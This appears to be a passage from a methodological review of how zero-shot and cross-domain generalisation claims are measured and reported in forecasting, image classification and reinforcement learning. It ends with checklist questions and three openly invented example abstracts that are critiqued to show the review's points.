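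Dong and colleagues say the main lesson of WILDS is that large gaps persist under natural shifts, even for methods that do very well on artificial ones. Averages can also hide a loss on one domain. In the unlearning study, the control model's average accuracy over the six DomainNet domains was 51.3 percent, half a point below the original CLIP's. On doodles, the worst domain for both models, the original CLIP scored 12.1 percent and the control 8.2 percent, almost a third lower.

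Worst-domain scores depend on how many domains a researcher tests. If a model's accuracies across domains follow a bell curve with an average of 70 percent and a standard deviation of 12 points, its worst score will typically be about 58 percent across 4 domains and about 45 percent across 33. Two worst-domain scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of domains, and even then a single small or badly labelled domain can determine both.

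Theory offers a compromise between the two measures. Li and colleagues use a standard inequality to limit the error in most domains instead of all of them. For a share 1 − κ of domains, the error is at most:

average error + √((1 − κ) / κ) · standard deviation

With an average error of 20 percent, a standard deviation of 12 points and κ at 0.1, at least 90 percent of domains have an error of no more than 56 percent. If the errors followed a bell curve, the figure would be about 35 percent. The 56 percent figure is higher because it holds for any shape of distribution.

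Li and colleagues also conclude that a strategy that works well for the average should work well for the worst case, because the same model complexity minimises the limits on both errors. This need not hold for the actual errors. Teney and colleagues found models on Waterbirds whose accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell while their accuracy on familiar data rose.

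## How can a zero-shot claim be classified and checked?

Readers need several facts to interpret a zero-shot score, including the number and variety of test domains, and papers often omit some of them. For forecasting, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a standard list of what to report in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*. They argue that researchers should treat "zero-shot" as a claim about evidence, and not only about whether the weights stayed fixed. Evidence here means everything the system could use, either through training before the test or through its input during the test.

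The paper is an argument without experiments, so its value depends on whether the list separates cases that a single score would mix up.

### Three sources of evidence

Suppose three systems forecast a café's sales, and none of them updates its weights on the café's records. Kong and colleagues would sort them by where their useful knowledge comes from:

- **A frozen language model.** LLMTime writes the past sales as strings of digits and has a model trained mainly on text continue the string. What transfers is whatever the model learned about sequences from text.
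- **Time-series pretraining.** Chronos and TimesFM learned from large collections of other series, and their weights hold the patterns.
- **Retrieved examples.** TS-RAG searches a store of past series for stretches that resemble the café's recent sales, looks up what followed each of them, and blends this with its own reading of the history.

Retrieval needs its own class because someone can change the store after training ends. Adding last month's figures from the café next door would alter the forecast even though the model stays frozen.

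The classification applies to one reported configuration of a model. TimeRAF, another retrieval system, is built on a pretrained forecaster, so with retrieval switched off it falls in the same class as Chronos. Its developers should also report the pretraining as a secondary source.

### What to disclose

Comparing two scores requires more than knowing the source. Kong and colleagues add four audit questions, about the task interface, the scored forecast, the context at prediction time and the budget, which together with the source make up their minimum disclosures.

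| Condition | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence access | Main source, other important sources, and the origin of pretraining data or retrieved examples | The same label covers very different kinds of knowledge |
| Task interface | Encoding or prompt, normalisation, usable history and horizon, and how the model generates a forecast | A better way of writing numbers as digits can look like a better model |
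| Forecast and scoring | Whether the score is for a single value or a distribution, any reduction from one to the other, and the metric | Reducing many sampled futures to their median changes what the score measures |
| Prediction-time context | Target history, other variables, text and retrieved series | One system may have useful series that its rival lacks |
| Resource budget | Model size, number of samples, and size of the retrieval store | A small fast model and a large slow one may share a ranking |

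They also want leaderboards to have separate tracks. A closed-evidence run may use only the target history and a declared pretrained model. A retrieval-declared run may also search a store, if its developers publish the store's contents and indexing date, the number of candidates and the method of combining them. An open-evidence run may use richer inputs, such as text or extra variables, but has to report them.

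Within a track, developers would remove or freeze one source at a time to find which one explains a gain. Suppose a retrieval system has an error of 0.60 and a plain pretrained model has an error of 0.68. If the retrieval system's error rises to 0.70 when its store is empty, its lead comes from the store, and it would lose to the pretrained model on the closed track.

Despite its name, the closed track would admit a model pretrained on the test series itself, as long as its developers declared the pretraining data. The tracks therefore complement the leakage rules of GIFT-Eval and fev-bench but cannot replace them.

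### Does the list work for images and control?

The three sources carry over to images fairly easily. CLIP relies on pretraining, and Qiao and colleagues added a second source by having a language model describe each class in various styles. The entry for prediction-time context is harder to adapt because an image classifier, unlike a forecaster, may have no target data beyond the image it is classifying, and any more gives it a real advantage.

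Two papers show how methods labelled zero-shot can use such extra evidence. *Transductive Zero-Shot and Few-Shot CLIP* (2024) classifies unlabelled target images jointly, so each prediction can depend on the others, and plots "zero-shot" accuracy against the number of images in the group. The method in *Improving Zero-Shot Models with Label Distribution Priors* (2022) needs an estimate of how common each label is in the target, though it was given no target images to learn from. When CLIP's guesses at the year a mobile phone was made were no better than chance, the method could do no better than draw years at random from that estimate.

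In control, the closest equivalent to Kong and colleagues' list is the formal definition in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which uses "context" for whatever distinguishes one environment from another, such as the random seed that generates a game level or the friction of a floor. An agent trains on one set of contexts for a fixed amount of experience and is then scored on another set. In Procgen, a collection of games that generate their own levels, the agent usually trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels and is then scored on levels drawn from the full range.

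Under this definition the agent may adapt to what it observes during one episode but not carry anything over to the next. Its record of the episode is like the target history in forecasting, except that the agent's own actions help produce it. The survey lists three ways to relax the rule: giving the agent data from the test environments, giving it a description of their contexts, or training it further in them. These match several of the grades of target access in image classification.

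A description of the context can be a strong hint, as when Prasanna and colleagues gave agents the length of a pole, but it does not always help. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an earlier comparison in which agents with direct access to the context did not consistently outperform agents without it. Papers should still report whether agents were given the context, because a simulator can supply exact values, such as friction, that are not available on a real floor.

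### Who chose the settings?

Kong and colleagues say that held-out scores are insufficient when development choices differ, but their list has no item on tuning. A forecasting model could meet every item on the list even if its developers had picked the context length that scored best on each test set.

OpenAI's paper on CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), acknowledges that the team "repeatedly queried performance on full validation sets" while developing the model, and that these sets often had thousands of labelled examples. It also calls its main collection of 27 datasets "undeniably co-adapted" with CLIP.

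Choosing prompts and settings with extra labelled data can inflate results substantially. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, but Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, point out that earlier researchers had used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt's wording and other settings. Without those extra examples, two standard selection methods did only slightly better than random choice and far worse than selection with held-out data. They conclude that earlier work had significantly overestimated what the models could do with a few examples. A zero-shot test has no labelled examples to select with, so a good prompt has to come from other datasets, from a default or from target labels, and a paper that uses target labels ought to mention it.

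Chen and Wang give an example of adequate disclosure. In a small exercise forecasting US inflation, industrial production and interest rates, they tested a simple transformer on 2020–2024. They then searched 192 further configurations, selected the best using pre-2020 data, and tested it on 2020–2024 again. They state that this period was no longer a fresh test because they had already inspected the earlier results. The selected model had a lower validation loss than the original (0.255 against 0.303) but a higher average test error, measured relative to a forecast that repeats the last value (0.987 against 0.926).

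The list also lacks entries for the number of test domains and a per-domain baseline. It covers where pretraining data came from, but not whether anyone compared those data with the test series. Chen and Wang recommend reporting the contamination status as "unverified" when nobody can check it, which is more useful than leaving it out.

### Other reporting schemes

The most developed scheme for describing generalisation experiments comes from language research. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, classified 619 experiments from 449 papers on five axes:

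- the motivation, such as practical use or fairness
- the type of generalisation, such as across tasks, languages or domains
- the type of shift between the datasets
- the source of the shift, from naturally different collections to fully artificial data
- the locus of the shift, meaning the stages of training and testing between which the data change

The published version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700 experiments. The project's website, GenBench, generates a small card on which researchers mark where each experiment falls in the taxonomy.

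The locus axis is the most useful one here. Hupkes and colleagues separate studies of a model instance, one particular set of weights, from studies of the procedure that produced it. DreamerV3 is evidence about a procedure, whereas frozen CLIP is a model instance. For a frozen model, the shift lies between pretraining and test data. Hupkes and colleagues recorded the type of shift as "assumed" most often at this locus, because the researchers had not examined how the two sets were related. The share of assumed shifts had risen over the preceding years, which they attribute to large training collections that are often private. They use "label shift" for a change in P(y | x), which is usually called concept shift.

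Other schemes record other things, and two of them have nearly the same name.

| Scheme | Field | Records | Has no place for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Forecasting | Information available before and during prediction, scoring and cost | Tuning, test domains, per-domain baseline |
| GenBench cards | Language | Purpose of the test, kind of shift and where it occurs | Amount of target data, tuning, baseline |
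| EvalCards | General-purpose AI models | Benchmark, metric, score and prompting | Pretraining overlap, tuning |
| Evaluation Cards | General-purpose AI models | Run settings, origin of results, agreement between sources | Decisions made before the final run |
| ★-Gen | Robots | What changed from a base task | What the robot's training data contained |

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) has a separate column for "zero-shot", but the label means only that the prompt contained no worked examples. A model trained on the whole benchmark could still have a result in that column.

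*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) offers ★-Gen, a way to describe how far a test is from a familiar task. A change is visual if the camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if the robot has to move differently. If the familiar task is "put carrot on plate", a new tablecloth is only a visual change, while replacing the carrot with a zucchini is all three. In the paper's trials, openly available robot models often struggled with semantic changes, although their pretraining included internet text.

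*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest framework, with entries for data splits, contamination and baselines. Its public tool fills in only what it can extract from published material, and leaves decisions such as pilot runs to separate records. The team applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run was missing. If researchers seldom publish even the prompt settings, readers can't expect a complete account of tuning and have to reconstruct it themselves.

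### Six questions for a reader

The steps below first establish what kind of claim a paper can make, then how far to trust its score.

1. **What did the researchers hold fixed?** Count the trained models. Ten datasets and ten sets of weights mean a fixed configuration, even if the paper speaks of "the model" throughout.
2. **What target data entered, and when?** Check the training batches, but also normalisation, prompts, retrieved examples, label frequencies and other test inputs. If target data changed the weights, the paper describes adaptation or ordinary training.
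3. **Who chose the settings, and with which scores?** This covers prompts, context lengths, starting weights and stopping points as well as learning rates. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label any result tuned on the target as such and to state how they limited access to it.
4. **Did pretraining cover the domain?** Look for the names and end dates of the pretraining data, and for a check against the test set. The exact version matters too. Chen and Wang found that the GIFT-Eval records for three leading forecasters name each model without fixing which revision of its weights produced the score.
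5. **How many test domains were there, and how different were they?** Count related datasets as a cluster, and note what changed: the look of the inputs, the classes, the task or the relation between input and label.
6. **Which per-domain baseline did the researchers run?** It should be a competitive model, tuned with the same effort, on the labelled target data that a user could realistically collect.

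### Three abstracts

The following abstracts are invented, as are their numbers. Each says that its method "generalises zero-shot across domains".

A network architecture with a single set of hyperparameters detects machine faults from vibration recordings, averaging 94 percent accuracy on ten datasets, each from a different kind of machine. According to the methods section, the team trained a new network on labelled recordings from each kind of machine and chose the hyperparameters by average validation accuracy over all ten datasets.

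The answer to the first question is enough to rule out the zero-shot claim, because every network was trained on data from the machine it was tested on. The hyperparameters were also chosen using labels from all ten machines. An accurate sentence would be: "One architecture with one set of hyperparameters, chosen on validation data from all ten machines and trained separately for each, averages 94 percent accuracy on held-out recordings."

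The missing experiment is to train a network on data from nine machines and test it, unchanged, on the tenth, repeating this until every machine has been the test machine. This is possible because all ten datasets have the same two labels, healthy and faulty. Testing the narrower claim that the recipe needs no new tuning would require applying it to machines that played no part in choosing the hyperparameters.

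A single pretrained forecaster has 30 percent less error than seasonal naive on 20 public datasets. Its weights stay frozen, and it receives the last 512 values of each series, a number the developers fixed before any testing. The pretraining data are public series up to the end of 2024. The test periods fall before that date, and the paper reports no check for overlap between the pretraining and test data.

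Here the zero-shot label is defensible in the forecasting sense, but "across domains" is not, because the 20 datasets may have been in the pretraining data. A more defensible claim would be "Given 512 past values and no weight updates, the model has 30 percent lower error than the seasonal naive baseline on 20 public datasets, whose overlap with its pretraining data is unverified."

The missing experiment would test the frozen model on outcomes from 2025 or later, in a field absent from its pretraining data, and compare it with a forecaster trained on the same histories. The choice of baseline could change the conclusion. If the trained forecaster had 35 percent less error than seasonal naive, the frozen model's error would be about 8 percent higher than the trained forecaster's (0.70 / 0.65).

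**Alignment with unlabelled target images.** An image classifier is trained on the labelled photographs, paintings and cartoons in PACS. The paper reports that adversarial alignment raises its accuracy on sketches from 78 to 84 percent "without target labels". The method section shows that alignment used all 3,929 sketches. According to an appendix, the team chose the weight of the alignment term by measuring accuracy on 790 labelled sketches, then tested on the other 3,139.

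This is domain adaptation, and "without target labels" is true only of the training step. An accurate version would be "Using 3,929 sketches without their labels for alignment, and the labels of 790 of them for tuning, raises accuracy on the remaining 3,139 from 78 to 84 percent."

To test the original claim, the team would withhold every sketch, align only the three source domains with one another, choose settings using validation data from those domains, and compare the result with ERM whose settings were chosen the same way. They would then repeat the test with photographs, paintings and cartoons each in turn as the target.
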